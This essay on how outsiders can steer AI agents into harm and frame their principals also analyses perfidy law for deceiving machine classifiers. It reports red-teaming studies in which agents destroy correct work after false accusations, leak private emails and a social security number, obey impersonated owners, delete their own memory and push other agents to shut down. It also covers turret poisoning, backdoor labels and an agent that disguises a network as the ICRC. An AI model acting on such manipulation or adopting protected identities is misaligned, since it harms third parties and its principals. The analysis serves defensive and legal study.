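Agents can also do harm by trying to fix something that is not broken. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* measured this with 365 tasks. In each one, the agent had produced or inherited correct work, then received a false claim that the work had caused a problem. The workspace contained evidence supporting the work, but the facts needed to settle the matter were on an outside system the agent could not reach. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more information.

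In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate for a fault. No replacement certificate is available, so removing the current one would cut off secure connections to the site. GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged this and removed the certificate anyway. Three other models kept it and asked the provider to check.

The researchers tested 14 models in Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 5 did the least damage, harming correct work in 12.5% of its runs, compared with roughly 20% for Claude Opus 5, 48% for GPT-5.6-Sol and about 60% for MiniMax-M2.7. Weaker models mostly accepted the blame and acted on it. Stronger models did damage less often, but when they did, they had often already found the evidence supporting the work. The software around the model again made a difference, with Grok 4.5's rate rising from 27% in Claude Code to 43% in OpenCode, a rival product.

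Accusations in the project's own files were especially effective. In about 40% of those runs, the agent accepted the accusation and made the destructive change. These rates come from deliberately difficult cases, in which the agent could not check the accusation and no human had to approve its actions. The manipulator also needs to know more than someone who posts a comment on a website, because the accusation has to refer to real work and sound like part of the project.

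The accusation includes no instructions for the agent, so the manipulator has limited control over the result. Its great advantage is that the manipulator can plausibly deny intending harm. If someone falsely told the wholesaler's agent that a payment to the dairy had gone to the wrong account, and the agent cancelled it, that person could later claim to have made an honest mistake, since people often make such mistakes.

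### Strangers and false owners

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make a small group of AI agents misbehave. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6, had real email accounts and could run programs. Each agent had an owner. The agents communicated by email and on the chat platform Discord, where people other than their owners could also talk to them. The study searched for weaknesses and gives no failure rates.

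Several agents harmed other people by doing what strangers asked. A researcher who did not own the agent Ash told it that he was running out of time to solve a technical problem. Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the contents of nine unrelated ones. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a social security number when asked for it directly, but disclosed it when asked for the whole email that contained it.

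A stranger gained far more power by posing as the owner. One researcher changed his Discord display name to that of Ash's owner, Chris. Ash noticed the trick in the channel where the two had been talking, because the account's permanent ID had not changed. But in a new private channel, Ash accepted the false name, deleted its own memory files and reassigned administrative access.

Another researcher gained lasting control over Ash without impersonating anyone. He persuaded Ash to co-write a "constitution" for the Discord server and save a link to the document in its memory. He could edit the document at any time, and he added holidays on which Ash was supposed to behave in particular ways. On one of them, Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and it shared the link with another agent without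 being asked.

The nearest thing to framing came after the two weeks had ended. A researcher, Natalie, posed as Chris and told Ash that a man called Haman Harasha was threatening Chris and all Jews. She asked Ash to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed its entire contact list and others. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but its account was suspended at the time for other reasons. Within minutes, people in the study were asking Natalie about the message. Nobody was defamed, because the name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the Book of Esther, but the same message with a real person's name could have harmed that person.

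Many other attempts failed. One agent refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even after several attempts to present this as a harmless exercise. One researcher tried to use an agent to spread malicious instructions to other agents, first in coded text and then in a picture of a note on a corkboard, and the agent recognised both. When somebody emailed two agents claiming to be their owner and said that an impostor had stolen his accounts, neither believed him. They checked by messaging the Discord account he said had been stolen, so this check would have failed if he had been telling the truth. Shapira and colleagues warn against reading much into the failures, because several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one of them succeeded.

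### From steering an agent to framing its principal

These studies show that outsiders can steer agents into doing harm. Framing the principal also requires a victim whose injury will cause trouble for the principal, a visible link between the agent and the principal, and a manipulator who stays hidden long enough.

The message about Haman Harasha came close to being a harmful act blamed on the agent's principal. It accused a named person, and Ash sent it from its own account to people who knew whose agent it was. Natalie was using Chris's name, so the agent's records would have implicated Chris. But the person accused was invented, and the recipients were mostly colleagues, who asked questions before condemning anybody. The study therefore doesn't show whether outsiders would have blamed Chris.

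An earlier incident in the same study suggests that an agent can be blamed instead of its owner. Natalie asked Ash to delete an email containing a fictional password, and Ash responded by wiping its own email setup. After Ash wrote about the episode on Moltbook, another agent put it on a public list of "arrests" for stealing credentials, even though Natalie had requested the deletion. The accusation would have been useless to a manipulator who wanted to hurt Ash's owner, Chris, because it was only against Ash.

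Framing needs all of these things at once, so any one attempt is probably less likely to succeed than the rates for steering alone suggest. An attacker can make up for this by trying repeatedly, since another comment or email takes almost no effort. But each failure may leave planted text for the principal to find, and an army or a company that knew someone was trying to trick its agent would have a much better defence against blame when the harm came.

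The researchers described here mostly tested whether they could steal data, run commands or damage somebody's work, and none of them set out to get a principal blamed. Real cases of framing would be hard to count, because a successful one looks like misconduct by the principal. Franklin and colleagues point out that an agent's behaviour is hard to trace back to the content that caused it. If nobody had kept a copy of the document about delivery terms, the police would have recorded that a wholesaler had cheated a dairy.

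## Permitted ruses, prohibited perfidy and where framing falls

The law of armed conflict lets enemies deceive each other in many ways. The main exception is the rule against perfidy in Article 37 of Additional Protocol I. An army that uses deception to make its enemy's guns fire on villagers is treacherous in the everyday sense, but the legal definition of perfidy is narrow and mostly excludes this kind of framing, although other rules forbid it.

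### Perfidy and ruses in Article 37

Article 37(1) forbids a party to kill, injure or capture an adversary, meaning the enemy it deceives, by resort to perfidy. A breach has four elements:

1. A party does something that invites the enemy's confidence.
2. The confidence concerns a protection under IHL, so the enemy believes either that he is safe from attack or that he has to spare somebody.
3. The party intends to betray that confidence.
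4. The deception leads to the death, injury or capture of an enemy.

The treaty gives four examples of perfidy: pretending to surrender or to negotiate under a flag of truce, pretending to be wounded or sick, pretending to be a civilian, and faking protected status with the signs or uniforms of the United Nations or of a state outside the conflict. A fighter who raises his hands and then shoots the enemy soldiers who come to take him prisoner meets all four elements. If he misses, he has still behaved perfidiously but has not breached Article 37, because the article prohibits the outcome and not the perfidious act itself, as Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis (2015) point out in *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict*.

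Article 37(2) permits ruses of war. A ruse misleads an enemy, or induces him to act recklessly, without inviting his confidence in a legal protection or breaking any other rule of IHL. The treaty's examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* (Onishi, 2023) quotes a longer list that the ICRC compiled from military manuals, which includes dummy tanks, moved landmarks, bogus signal messages and the use of the enemy's own passwords. It also quotes the legal scholar Robert Kolb's shorthand that perfidy deceives the enemy about the law rather than about a fact, as a ruse does.

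This shorthand helps with AI-generated fakes. Akkuş (2025), in *Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions*, argues that a fake video of a unit surrendering could be perfidious if the unit then attacked an enemy who had stopped firing. That seems right. He says the same of a fake video in which a commander orders his troops into a trap, but this is harder to accept because soldiers who obey a false order are not relying on any legal protection, and military manuals treat bogus messages as ruses. An indirect prompt injection is in effect a false order to an AI agent, so it too would usually count as a deception about fact.

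Other cases are difficult because nobody knows what the victim was thinking. Onishi discusses a bomb hidden in a parked car. A soldier who walks past it probably does so because the car looks harmless, which is a mistake of fact. If the car is driving towards him, he may hold his fire because he thinks he is not allowed to shoot at a civilian vehicle, which is a mistake about the law. Onishi suggests asking whether the method would foreseeably lead a reasonable commander to decide on the basis of legal protections.

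Courts have given little guidance. US military prosecutors charged Abd al-Hadi al-Iraqi, an insurgent commander, with perfidy over a 2003 bombing in Kabul, in which a vehicle that looked civilian blew up beside a bus carrying German soldiers. He pleaded guilty in 2022 to lesser charges that still related to perfidy, so there was no ruling on the merits. The issue arose again in January 2026, when the New York Times reported on a US strike that had killed eleven people on a boat in September 2025. Zagaris (2026) writes that the military used a secret aircraft painted to look like a civilian plane, and asks whether the strike broke the law against perfidy.

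### Why the law tolerates some lies

Soldiers who stop firing at a white flag take a risk because they expect the flag to be genuine. If people who surrendered often turned out to be armed, soldiers would start shooting at white flags. The Lieber Code, which the US Army adopted in 1863, even allowed that abuse of a protective flag could be a good reason to stop respecting such flags. When states drafted the Protocol, Ireland's delegation argued that many of the Geneva rules worked only if combatants had the will to apply them, so anything that weakened that will was particularly wicked.

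A dummy tank does no such damage, because an enemy who shells it wastes ammunition but gains no new reason to mistreat prisoners or civilians.

The ICRC at first wanted a broader rule against betraying an enemy's confidence, covering moral as well as legal obligations. Several states found this too vague and insisted on tying the rule to legal protections. In *Law-of-War Perfidy* (2014), Watts argues that states have narrowed the idea too far. In his view, a single act of perfidy can permanently end any chance of humane dealings between two enemies, and the current rule is inadequate to prevent this.

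Watts divides perfidy into three categories. Simple perfidy abuses a protection but does not kill, injure or capture anyone. Prohibited perfidy does kill, injure or capture someone, and so breaches Article 37. Grave perfidy causes death or serious injury by misusing a protective emblem such as the red cross, and the Protocol classes it among the most serious war crimes.

Suppose soldiers dress as civilians, walk past a checkpoint and blow up an unoccupied fuel depot. This is simple perfidy, because Article 37 does not cover the destruction of property. The attack may still give them a large advantage, and the guards will be more suspicious of civilians afterwards. Onishi argues that losses of this kind could lead an army to fear the people it is supposed to protect.

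However, the drafters required a harmful result so that a soldier could still lawfully play dead to save his own life. A ban on every false claim to protection would have outlawed this.

In *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (2023), Corn, a former US Army lawyer, proposes a way around this problem by making attempted perfidy a crime. He thinks it illogical to excuse a fighter who poses as a civilian in order to kill but fails. Prosecutors would have to prove that the fighter specifically intended to exploit the enemy's respect for the law and do immediate harm. A soldier who plays dead to survive would not have that intent, nor would many irregular fighters who simply don't wear uniforms. Corn finds much better support for the view that fighting without a uniform is not in itself a war crime.

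Corn concedes that perfidy prosecutions are rare and that prosecutions for attempted perfidy would be too. He puts more weight on commanders' duty to prevent such conduct. The shortage of cases has left basic questions unsettled, such as how directly the deception has to cause the harm and whether an accomplice can be guilty.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the ban on perfidy covers capture. The Protocol includes it, but the older Hague Regulations of 1907, which apply alongside the Protocol, mention only treacherous killing and wounding. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, also leaves capture out. CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war* contrasts the US military's manual, which refers to killing or wounding, with the ICRC's study of customary law, which includes capture.

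The difference could have mattered in Colombia in 2008, when government forces posed as a humanitarian organisation and arrived in a white helicopter to recover hostages from the FARC, a rebel group. They also captured rebel leaders. The operation could have been unlawful perfidy if the rule covers capture and applies in civil wars, but the captures did not breach the rule if it covers only killing and wounding. The dispute matters less for framing, because the victims of framing are usually not the enemy.

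### Emblems and uniforms

Articles 38 and 39 contain separate bans on misusing particular symbols. Nobody has to be hurt for a party to break them.

Article 38 prohibits improper use of the red cross and its equivalents, deliberate misuse of other protective signs such as the flag of truce, and use of the United Nations emblem without permission. Article 39 prohibits any use in an armed conflict of the flags, military emblems or uniforms of states that are not taking part. It also prohibits using the enemy's flags, emblems or uniforms while attacking or "in order to shield, favour, protect or impede military operations", but the wording leaves room for other uses.

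These bans are broader than the perfidy rule because they apply even without casualties, but narrower because they cover only the symbols themselves. Henderson and colleagues give the example of a soldier who wants to scout a prison camp before a breakout. He breaks the law if he wears a false ICRC armband to get in, but technically not if he merely tells the guards that he works for the ICRC.

Article 39 leaves the existing rules on espionage and on flags at sea unchanged. By long custom, a warship may fly a false flag if it replaces it with its own before opening fire. This custom bears on a long-running argument about HMAS *Sydney*, an Australian warship lost in 1941 after it came close to the German raider *Kormoran*. Some people insisted that only perfidy could explain the *Sydney*'s approach, and suggested that the *Kormoran* had flown a Norwegian flag or pretended to surrender. An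 official inquiry in 2009 found no evidence for these theories. The false flag alone would have been a lawful ruse if the Germans had replaced it before firing, but an attack under a false surrender would have been perfidy.

### The turret, element by element

Kwik asks whether it is perfidy to trick a system into sparing fighters, for instance by making it classify soldiers in special sunglasses as ICRC staff. Such tricks resemble the treaty's own examples of perfidy, but they are not framing, because no third party is harmed. He judges the massacre with the turtles under a different rule, so how Article 37 applies to framing has to be inferred from its wording.

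In the version with the patterned bags, the villagers wrongly believe that the bags are ordinary, and the army wrongly believes that its turret can recognise a rifle. Neither belief concerns a protection under IHL, even if one assumes that a machine can give its confidence. The army is relying on its equipment and is mistaken about what the villagers are carrying, so by Kolb's test this is a deception about fact.

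Perfidy makes the enemy see a protection that does not exist, whereas the bags make the turret overlook one that does. Henderson and colleagues discuss an example by Blaise Cathcart, in which someone alters an enemy's targeting database so that a military headquarters appears as a hospital, and the enemy holds fire because it respects the law. They think this would be perfidy only if the headquarters was directly involved in operations to kill, injure or capture the enemy. A manipulator who wanted to frame the enemy would do the reverse and make a real hospital appear as a headquarters. The enemy would believe the law permitted a strike, its drones would bomb the hospital, and the world would blame it for the attack.

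So the manipulator does not intend to betray an adversary's confidence, which is the kind Article 37 protects. It is fair to say that his conduct is wrong because it betrays the villagers, who walk past the turret every day because they count on being treated as civilians. But the villagers are not fighting anybody, so Article 37 does not cover their trust.

The result raises the same problem, because the people who died are not the enemy whom the manipulator deceived. If the pattern had made the turret fire on the army's own soldiers, the victims would have been the manipulator's adversaries. That would still not be perfidy, because the deception would again concern a fact.

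The 1907 rule fits framing slightly better. It forbids killing or wounding "treacherously individuals belonging to the hostile nation or army" (quoted in Price 2020), which could include a villager who belongs to the nation but not to its army. Onishi also notes that lawyers once understood treachery as any breach of good faith, whether or not it involved a legal protection. Giving people presents that cause them to be shot could well qualify under that definition.

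This argument works only if the villagers belong to the nation that owns the turret. In Kwik's story Alpha is occupying the town, so the dead are probably not Alpha's people. Lawyers also dispute whether treachery still has its wider meaning now that the Protocol has defined perfidy. The argument is even weaker in a civil war. A commentary on the Rome Statute, quoted by the Case Matrix Network, a collector of legal sources on war crimes, describes the victim in such a war as a person taking part in the fighting on the opposing side.

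### Variants that come closer to perfidy

Suppose the turret's software learns from every engagement. Kwik describes how outsiders can corrupt a spam filter that learns this way by sending it harmless messages that resemble spam until it starts to ignore real spam. Beta's fighters could corrupt the turret in a similar way by dressing as farmers every few days, walking up to the perimeter with hidden rifles and opening fire. The turret gradually learns that people dressed as farmers are dangerous, and eventually it shoots a family on its way to the fields.

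Pretending to be a civilian is one of the treaty's examples of perfidy. If the fighters get close because the guards feel bound to spare farmers, and then kill or wound a guard, they breach Article 37 regardless of what the turret learns. If they damage only the turret, they commit simple perfidy. If they shoot at the guards and miss, Corn's crime of attempted perfidy would cover them. It probably would not cover fighters who aimed at nobody and only wanted to retrain the turret, because they would not have intended immediate harm to the enemy.

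None of this brings the family's deaths under Article 37, because the family is not the adversary. This result is uncomfortable, since these raids do exactly the damage the rule is meant to prevent. Guards who have been shot at by attackers disguised as farmers may become quicker to shoot at real farmers. In the turret, the same change would happen in software, and it could spread to every other turret that received the same update.

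A lawyer who gave priority to the purpose of Article 37 could therefore argue that the family died as a result of perfidy. That argument is difficult to make because the text requires the death, injury or capture of an adversary, and states chose this narrow definition after rejecting a broader one.

The manipulator could also stamp the army's own badge on the bags. The villagers would then take them for a gift from the garrison, and after the shooting they would be even more likely to believe that the army had planned it. This would not be perfidy, because an enemy's badge does not signal any protection under IHL, but it probably would violate Article 39. The manipulator wants the army to withdraw its turrets, so he would be using the badge to impede a military operation, and he could be in breach on this ground even if the turret never fired. If handing out the bags is itself an attack,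 he would also be using the badge while attacking.

A manipulator could more easily avoid breaching Article 39 when the targeted agent works with text. The manipulator could send the army's planning agent a false order that contained the army's real password but none of its emblems. The manuals Onishi quotes count using enemy passwords as a ruse, so the password alone would probably not make the order unlawful.

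A red cross on the bags would be a clearer violation, this time of Article 38. It would also damage the trust the emblem depends on, because villagers who saw this happen might flee the next genuine aid delivery. By Henderson and colleagues' reasoning, though, a vendor who claimed to work for the Red Cross but displayed no emblem would not have violated Article 38.

### Why framing is still unlawful

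A deception that is not perfidy can still be unlawful, because Article 37(2) protects a ruse only if it also infringes no other rule of international law that applies in armed conflict. Kolb's test can establish that the bags deceive the army about a fact, but not that handing them out is lawful.

In a post for the Lieber Institute, Kwik concludes that Beta's distribution of the turtles was itself an attack on civilians, carried out through Alpha's guns. On his analysis, it violated Article 51(2), which forbids making civilians the object of attack. He adds that those responsible might be liable under Article 85(3)(a), which makes such attacks a grave breach of the Protocol if they are wilful and cause death or serious injury. The same reasoning should apply to the bags, because the manipulator again wants the turret to shoot villagers.

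This conclusion depends on treating the manipulator as the attacker. If he is not, he still has the weaker duties that apply outside attacks. Kwik argues that these duties forbid a countermeasure that will obviously cause the enemy's system to rampage through a crowded street.

A prosecutor might therefore lose little by not charging perfidy. Perfidy is a grave breach only when it involves a protective emblem or similar sign, whereas a deliberate attack that kills civilians can be a grave breach without one.

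These rules are harder to apply to the false blame. Suppose Beta published photographs of the dead villagers and accused Alpha of murdering them. Article 37(2) lists misinformation as a ruse, but it describes ruses as acts meant to mislead an adversary, and Beta would be misleading journalists, foreign governments and the villagers' relatives. The express permission for ruses therefore does not clearly cover the lie. Articles 37 to 39 do not prohibit it either, unless Beta misuses an emblem or uniform in the process. Under these articles and the rules on attacks, Beta would be responsible for the villagers' deaths, but probably not for falsely blaming Alpha.

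## Whether deceiving a machine can be perfidy

The patterned bags mislead the turret about a fact, so handing them out would not be perfidy even if a turret could trust people. The answer is less clear when the deception concerns a legal protection. Suppose Beta's soldiers wear a pattern that makes Alpha's turret classify them as medics. The turret holds its fire, and the soldiers walk up to the perimeter and kill the guards. Dressing as medics to fool a human sentry would have been perfidy, but no human on Alpha's side was watching.

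Article 37 requires an act "inviting the confidence of an adversary to lead him to believe" that the law protects him or obliges him to protect somebody else. Beta's soldiers killed enemies by deliberately exploiting a protection, so only the requirements of confidence and belief are in doubt. A classifier turns an image into a label and a probability, which few people would call a belief. Did Beta lead its adversary to believe anything if it misled only a machine acting for that adversary?

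Nobody has framed Alpha in this story, but whether deceiving a machine can be perfidy still matters for framing. It affects how far armies can risk letting their weapons spare people, and a weapon that spares fewer people is easier to turn against bystanders.

### The hacked pacemakers

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an expert group's account of how international law applies to cyber operations, includes a case that divided the group. *Perfidy in Cyberspace* (2020), by Price, a lawyer in the US Marine Corps, builds on that case with a scenario in which an enemy learns which American and allied military officials have internet-connected pacemakers. Just before attacking, the enemy sends the devices malicious software, which they accept as an update from the civilian manufacturer. The pacemakers then malfunction on command, killing a few senior officers and defence officials. Price assumes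 that the officials were lawful targets, so the only issue is the deception.

Most of the Manual's experts thought that this would be perfidy. The others disagreed because, in their view, "confidence presupposes human involvement".

CCDCOE's *Scenario 15* describes a similar killing with an insulin pump. Malware identifies itself to the pump as a medical provider with permission to set doses, then gives a diabetic commander an overdose. No one on the commander's side, including the commander himself, makes a judgment that the attackers could distort. CCDCOE sets out both views without choosing between them.

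### The human reading

Price sides with the minority. His argument from the text has four steps:

1. An adversary is a party to the conflict or the people who fight for it. The rule is about killing, injuring or capturing an adversary, and nobody can kill or injure a computer.
2. Confidence means trust, and the adversary has to believe something about legal protection. Computers process information but have no beliefs, and the law leaves decisions about protection to commanders.
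3. The US statute on military commissions and the International Criminal Court's definition of the crime both refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons".
4. Perfidy therefore requires the deception of a human being.

The argument that deceiving a machine can be perfidy does not require a turret to be an adversary, because Alpha is the adversary and the dispute is over whether Alpha can rely on a legal protection through its turret. The criminal definitions are not decisive either, because states can define a crime more narrowly than the underlying rule. The word "believe" is a more serious obstacle because it is in the treaty itself.

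Price also opposes widening the rule. A pacemaker installs a file because the file meets certain conditions, so he thinks it makes no sense to ask whether the pacemaker trusted the sender's civilian status. Designers could program it to record "Update accepted due to civilian, non-combatant status", but it would work as before. Private companies also own most of the internet, so malware that blends into its surroundings will nearly always look civilian. Price expects states would ignore a rule against such camouflage. He would rather have armies guard their computers as they already guard their passwords.

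He concedes that his position produces odd results, and illustrates this with three versions of the pacemaker case. In version A, the pacemaker accepts the update automatically. In version B, the official has to approve it on his phone, and does so because it seems to come from the manufacturer. In version C, the official has chosen to approve updates himself, but the malware switches the setting to automatic. The official dies in all three versions, yet only version B is perfidy on the human reading.

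Price answers that the law often draws arbitrary lines, and that the wrong in perfidy is the deception, not the death of a lawful target. He argues that if nobody was deceived, people have no new reason to distrust each other's messages. This argument works reasonably well for version A but is less convincing for version C, because the attacker avoids the charge by taking away the victim's chance to refuse.

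Two other scholars at first took a similar view of AI. In preliminary thoughts from 2024 on systems tricked into sparing fighters, Kwik preferred to read "adversary" as referring to a human, because machines only execute their programming. He accepted that one could instead treat such a system as an extension of its deployer's will, so that tricking the system would mean tricking the deployer.

*Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (August 2025), by Dora Velenczei, a doctoral researcher at Monash University in Australia, discusses an example from the lawyer Bill Boothby in which a weapon holds its fire when it detects a white flag and an enemy exploits this to attack soldiers. Velenczei concluded that an autonomous system's capacity to be deceived in the sense of Article 37 was "highly limited, if not impossible", because it cannot rely on anyone in the way a person does. She also noted an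 emerging debate over whether the law should treat a machine's decision-making as a kind of belief. Boothby published a book on AI warfare in January 2025, but his slides presenting the project that December, *AI Warfare and the Law* (Boothby, 2025), still included the meaning of "think, confidence, belief" among their closing points.

### The functional reading

Kwik and Velenczei have since changed sides in this debate. In June 2026 they wrote *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict*, a post for the Lieber Institute, with Samuel White of the National University of Singapore. The post describes a hypothetical convoy on a contested highway at dusk. Its vehicles transmit humanitarian identification codes, move like an evacuation and match entries in a register of protected vehicles. An AI surveillance system classifies the convoy as medical and recommends sparing it. A second system,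 which controls the weapons, accepts this and withholds fire. Minutes later the convoy, which has no people in it, releases drones that kill and wound the defenders.

They argue that this is perfidy under the existing law:

1. The ban on perfidy exists to keep signs of protection reliable, not to protect anyone's feeling of trust.
2. A system that classifies a convoy as medical, and for that reason does not attack it, has done what a trusting soldier would do.
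3. Where a machine stands in for human decision-making, the law should treat it as an extension of that decision-making.
4. An enemy who deliberately induces this restraint and exploits it to harm people has therefore committed perfidy, whether or not a human was fooled.

They still require that a person who designed, deployed or directed the deceiving system meant to exploit a legal protection, so it does not matter whether the system itself can intend anything.

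This definition is narrower than the one most of the Tallinn experts seem to have had in mind. The attacker has to simulate a protected status, and the target has to respond with the restraint the law requires. Installing a false update does not spare anyone, so the pacemaker killings might not count as perfidy even on the functional reading. The same restriction answers much of Price's worry about camouflage, because malware that nobody notices has not induced anyone to honour a protection, even if it looks civilian.

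The functional reading seems better for disputes between states. Alpha chose to let a machine apply the law on its behalf, and its soldiers died because the machine applied it. It would be strange for Alpha to lose the rule's protection by automating its compliance. A criminal court would have more difficulty adopting this reading, because the ICC's definition refers to persons and courts are reluctant to extend a crime beyond its wording. A state could therefore breach Article 37 even if no court would convict the soldiers who carried out the deception.

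### A distracted operator, meaningless noise and an unknown label

Many armed systems leave the final decision to a person. If Beta's pattern puts the word "medic" on an operator's screen and the operator cancels the shot, Beta has deceived a human. Kwik thought in 2024 that perfidy would be easier to argue in such a case, and Velenczei makes a similar point about remotely operated systems. On the functional reading, the operator's presence makes no difference.

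But an operator who handles hundreds of recommendations a day may accept this one without thinking about medics. On the human reading, it would then be unclear whether he had believed anything, and the lawfulness of Beta's trick might depend on how attentive he was, which Beta could not know in advance.

The operator may also be far from the guards who die. The Tallinn experts accepted that the person deceived and the person killed can be different people, but according to Price, the US statute and the ICC's definition apparently require them to be the same. A prosecutor might therefore fail even if the operator testified to having been deceived.

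Framing does not become perfidy because a human operator is deceived. If Beta made an operator's screen label a hospital as a headquarters and he approved a strike on it, Beta would have deceived a human, but not into honouring a protection, so the deception would not be perfidy under either reading.

The convoy could also broadcast a signal that sounds like random noise to a person but that Alpha's system classifies as "medical convoy". It would display no red cross and send no recognised code. White and colleagues regard this as equivalent to a false emblem if the attackers engineered the noise to produce that classification. On the human reading, it is not perfidy unless the classification reaches a person who relies on it.

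Their answer makes it hard to separate perfidy from electronic warfare, where jamming and confusing the enemy's sensors are ordinary ruses. Henderson and colleagues address a similar problem. They consider an underwater drone built to look like a fish, and ask whether its owner has deliberately tried to invite confidence in a protected status or has only taken advantage of the enemy's failure to notice the drone. The fish is closer to camouflage. By the same reasoning, noise that makes a convoy disappear from Alpha's screens is a ruse, while noise chosen because it produces the label "medical convoy" is an attempt to exploit the law. An investigator would probably have to run the noise through Alpha's own model to tell the two apart, because listening to a recording would not reveal the difference.

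Sometimes the manipulator doesn't know what label a pattern produces. Beta's engineers might find by trial and error that turrets never fire at anyone wearing a certain fabric, without learning whether the turrets classify the wearer as a civilian, an aid worker or a bush. Kwik points out that intent to abuse the law is easier to establish if the manipulator knowingly makes the machine apply a protected label. Engineers who only wanted their soldiers to be overlooked have not clearly intended to betray anyone's confidence in the law, so the fabric looks more like camouflage on both readings.

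That gives engineers who suspect their fabric works by imitating aid workers a reason not to test it, so that they can later say they didn't know. White and colleagues leave open whether foreseeability or recklessness should ever be enough. If intent remains the standard, evidence of it will often have to come from the design of the trick. For example, soldiers who planted a backdoor that made the turret output "Red Cross staff" could hardly claim to have found that label by chance.

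### The compliance paradox

An army that wants to use its weapons lawfully has to design them to recognise protected people and objects. This is technically feasible, at least for emblems. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows a standard image-recognition program detecting the red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. A weapon with such a program can hold its fire when it detects an emblem, but an enemy who can imitate the features the program detects can then get past the weapon.

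White and colleagues call this a compliance paradox, because the more faithfully an army's systems respect protected status, the more an unscrupulous enemy can exploit them. Suppose Alpha's turret spares every vehicle with a red cross, and Beta uses fake ambulances to kill ten guards. Alpha's engineers could respond by making the turret require further proof before it holds fire. A real ambulance with a broken radio might then fail the test and be fired on.

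Price foresaw much of this in 2020. He gives the example of a sticker that an autonomous weapon mistakes for a red cross, though it looks nothing like one to a human. He warned that if soldiers could lawfully wear such stickers, armies might give up on weapons that were better than people at telling civilians from fighters, or loosen the standards in the weapons' programming.

White and colleagues think that a machine that applies a rule consistently is vulnerable to deception because it is predictable. An enemy can probe it until he knows what makes it hold fire. A trick that works on one machine may also work on a whole fleet, and an attacker with many automated vehicles can repeat it without having to find soldiers willing to pose as medics. White and colleagues also see some merit in Boothby's observation that a machine might seem harder to deceive than a soldier, because the sight of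 a wounded man does not move it.

They use the paradox to argue for the functional reading: if enemies may lawfully exploit the restraint a state programs into its weapons, the state has a strong incentive to program less of it. This is a persuasive argument about what the law should be, but it is weaker evidence of what Article 37 already means, because treaties can have gaps that nobody would choose. A ban would also help only to the extent that enemies obeyed it or feared punishment. If Alpha expects Beta to cheat, it will be tempted to reprogram its turrets whichever reading is correct.

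Price proposes changing a different rule, by extending the ban on misusing emblems to images designed to look like an emblem to a machine. Nobody would then have to decide what a machine believes. Price notes, though, that civilians have no emblem. His amendment would cover the sticker that a turret classifies as a red cross, but not the sunglasses that make it classify soldiers as ordinary villagers. States that also wanted to protect restraint toward civilians would still need the functional reading or a new rule.

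Better engineering can make machines harder to deceive. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) calls for the models that read protective signs to be hardened against deliberate manipulation, and cryptographically authenticated emblems would be harder to fake. These measures give less protection to people who carry no sign.

The paradox also helps a manipulator who wants Alpha to be blamed for killing civilians. If fake ambulances have led Alpha to reduce the weight its turrets give to the red cross, the manipulator can more easily get one to fire on a real ambulance. Alpha's records would then show that its engineers had made this change deliberately. Even if Alpha could prove that Beta had caused the shooting, many people would hold that decision against Alpha.

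### Agents that teach themselves to pose as the Red Cross

Both readings of Article 37 require a human who intends the deception. In *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?*, a December 2025 post for the Lieber Institute, Kwik and Wiese consider deception that no human intends. They focus on cyber-defence agents, which detect attacks on a military network and decide how to respond. Lawyers have treated these agents as fairly harmless because they only defend.

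Developers can train such an agent by reinforcement learning, which means that the agent tries out actions and learns to repeat those that serve its goal. The goal might be to minimise the number of successful attacks. Kwik and Wiese describe how this could go wrong:

1. The agent finds in past data that attackers seldom target systems belonging to the ICRC, or reads online that the ICRC's status provides protection.
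2. It already has the ability to create decoys, such as a fake system that resembles somebody else's.
3. It disguises part of the military network as an ICRC system.
4. A law-abiding enemy breaks off its attack, so the agent has learned that the disguise works.

The Asser Institute's *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* points out that an AI agent could adopt a disguise before its operator noticed, because agents work at machine speed. It presents this as a risk that follows from what the agents can do, not as something that has happened.

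The disguise would not breach the perfidy rule, because it harms no enemy and nobody intended it. It might still breach Article 38. That ban is absolute, so Kwik and Wiese's initial assessment is that a breach does not depend on whether the operator intended or foresaw the misuse. Nor does it depend on whether the disguise fools a person or the enemy's AI system, so the dispute about machine belief is irrelevant to this rule.

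The outcome could depend on which identity the agent picks. Kwik and Wiese think posing as a civilian network would probably be permissible in pure defence, where it resembles camouflage. Posing as an enemy network would break the ban on using enemy emblems only if that ban covers protecting military operations as well as attacking.

Lawyers also disagree about what counts as an emblem online. A fake website displaying a red cross is a fairly clear case, but domain names, network addresses and the data attached to messages are disputed. The Tallinn experts split over whether an email that falsely appears to come from an "@icrc.org" address misuses the emblem. CCDCOE considers a scenario in which a state hacks a Red Cross phone app and uses it to announce an aid distribution beside a bridge, so that crowds of civilians block the enemy's reinforcements. It finds no perfidy, because the message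 deceived civilians and not the adversary, but finds an arguable breach of the emblem rules, partly because the app's name contains the protected words "Red Cross".

Kwik and Wiese suggest that developers add human-supervised training on which signs, domains and addresses an agent may never imitate. They admit that this is technically difficult because an agent can act in so many ways. A list of forbidden addresses would also miss imitations that the developers had not thought of.

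Kwik and Wiese do not discuss a manipulator, but one could exploit their scenario. Beta could attack Alpha's network every night and break off whenever it encountered anything that resembled an ICRC system. Alpha's agent would learn that this disguise was the best defence, and Beta could then publish screenshots of a military network disguised as an ICRC system. The ICRC would be the third-party victim, because its staff depend on fighters trusting the red cross emblem. On Kwik and Wiese's reading, Alpha could not clear itself of the breach by proving that no one had ordered the disguise.

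A dishonest state could exploit the same uncertainty. Alpha might have trained its agent to impersonate the ICRC and, once the impersonation was exposed, claim that the agent had learned to do it by itself. White and colleagues expect states to make such claims about perfidy, and say that checking the claims would probably require access to the system and knowledge of earlier design choices. The fake ICRC website would look the same whether Alpha had planned it, Beta had provoked it or the agent had come up with it alone.

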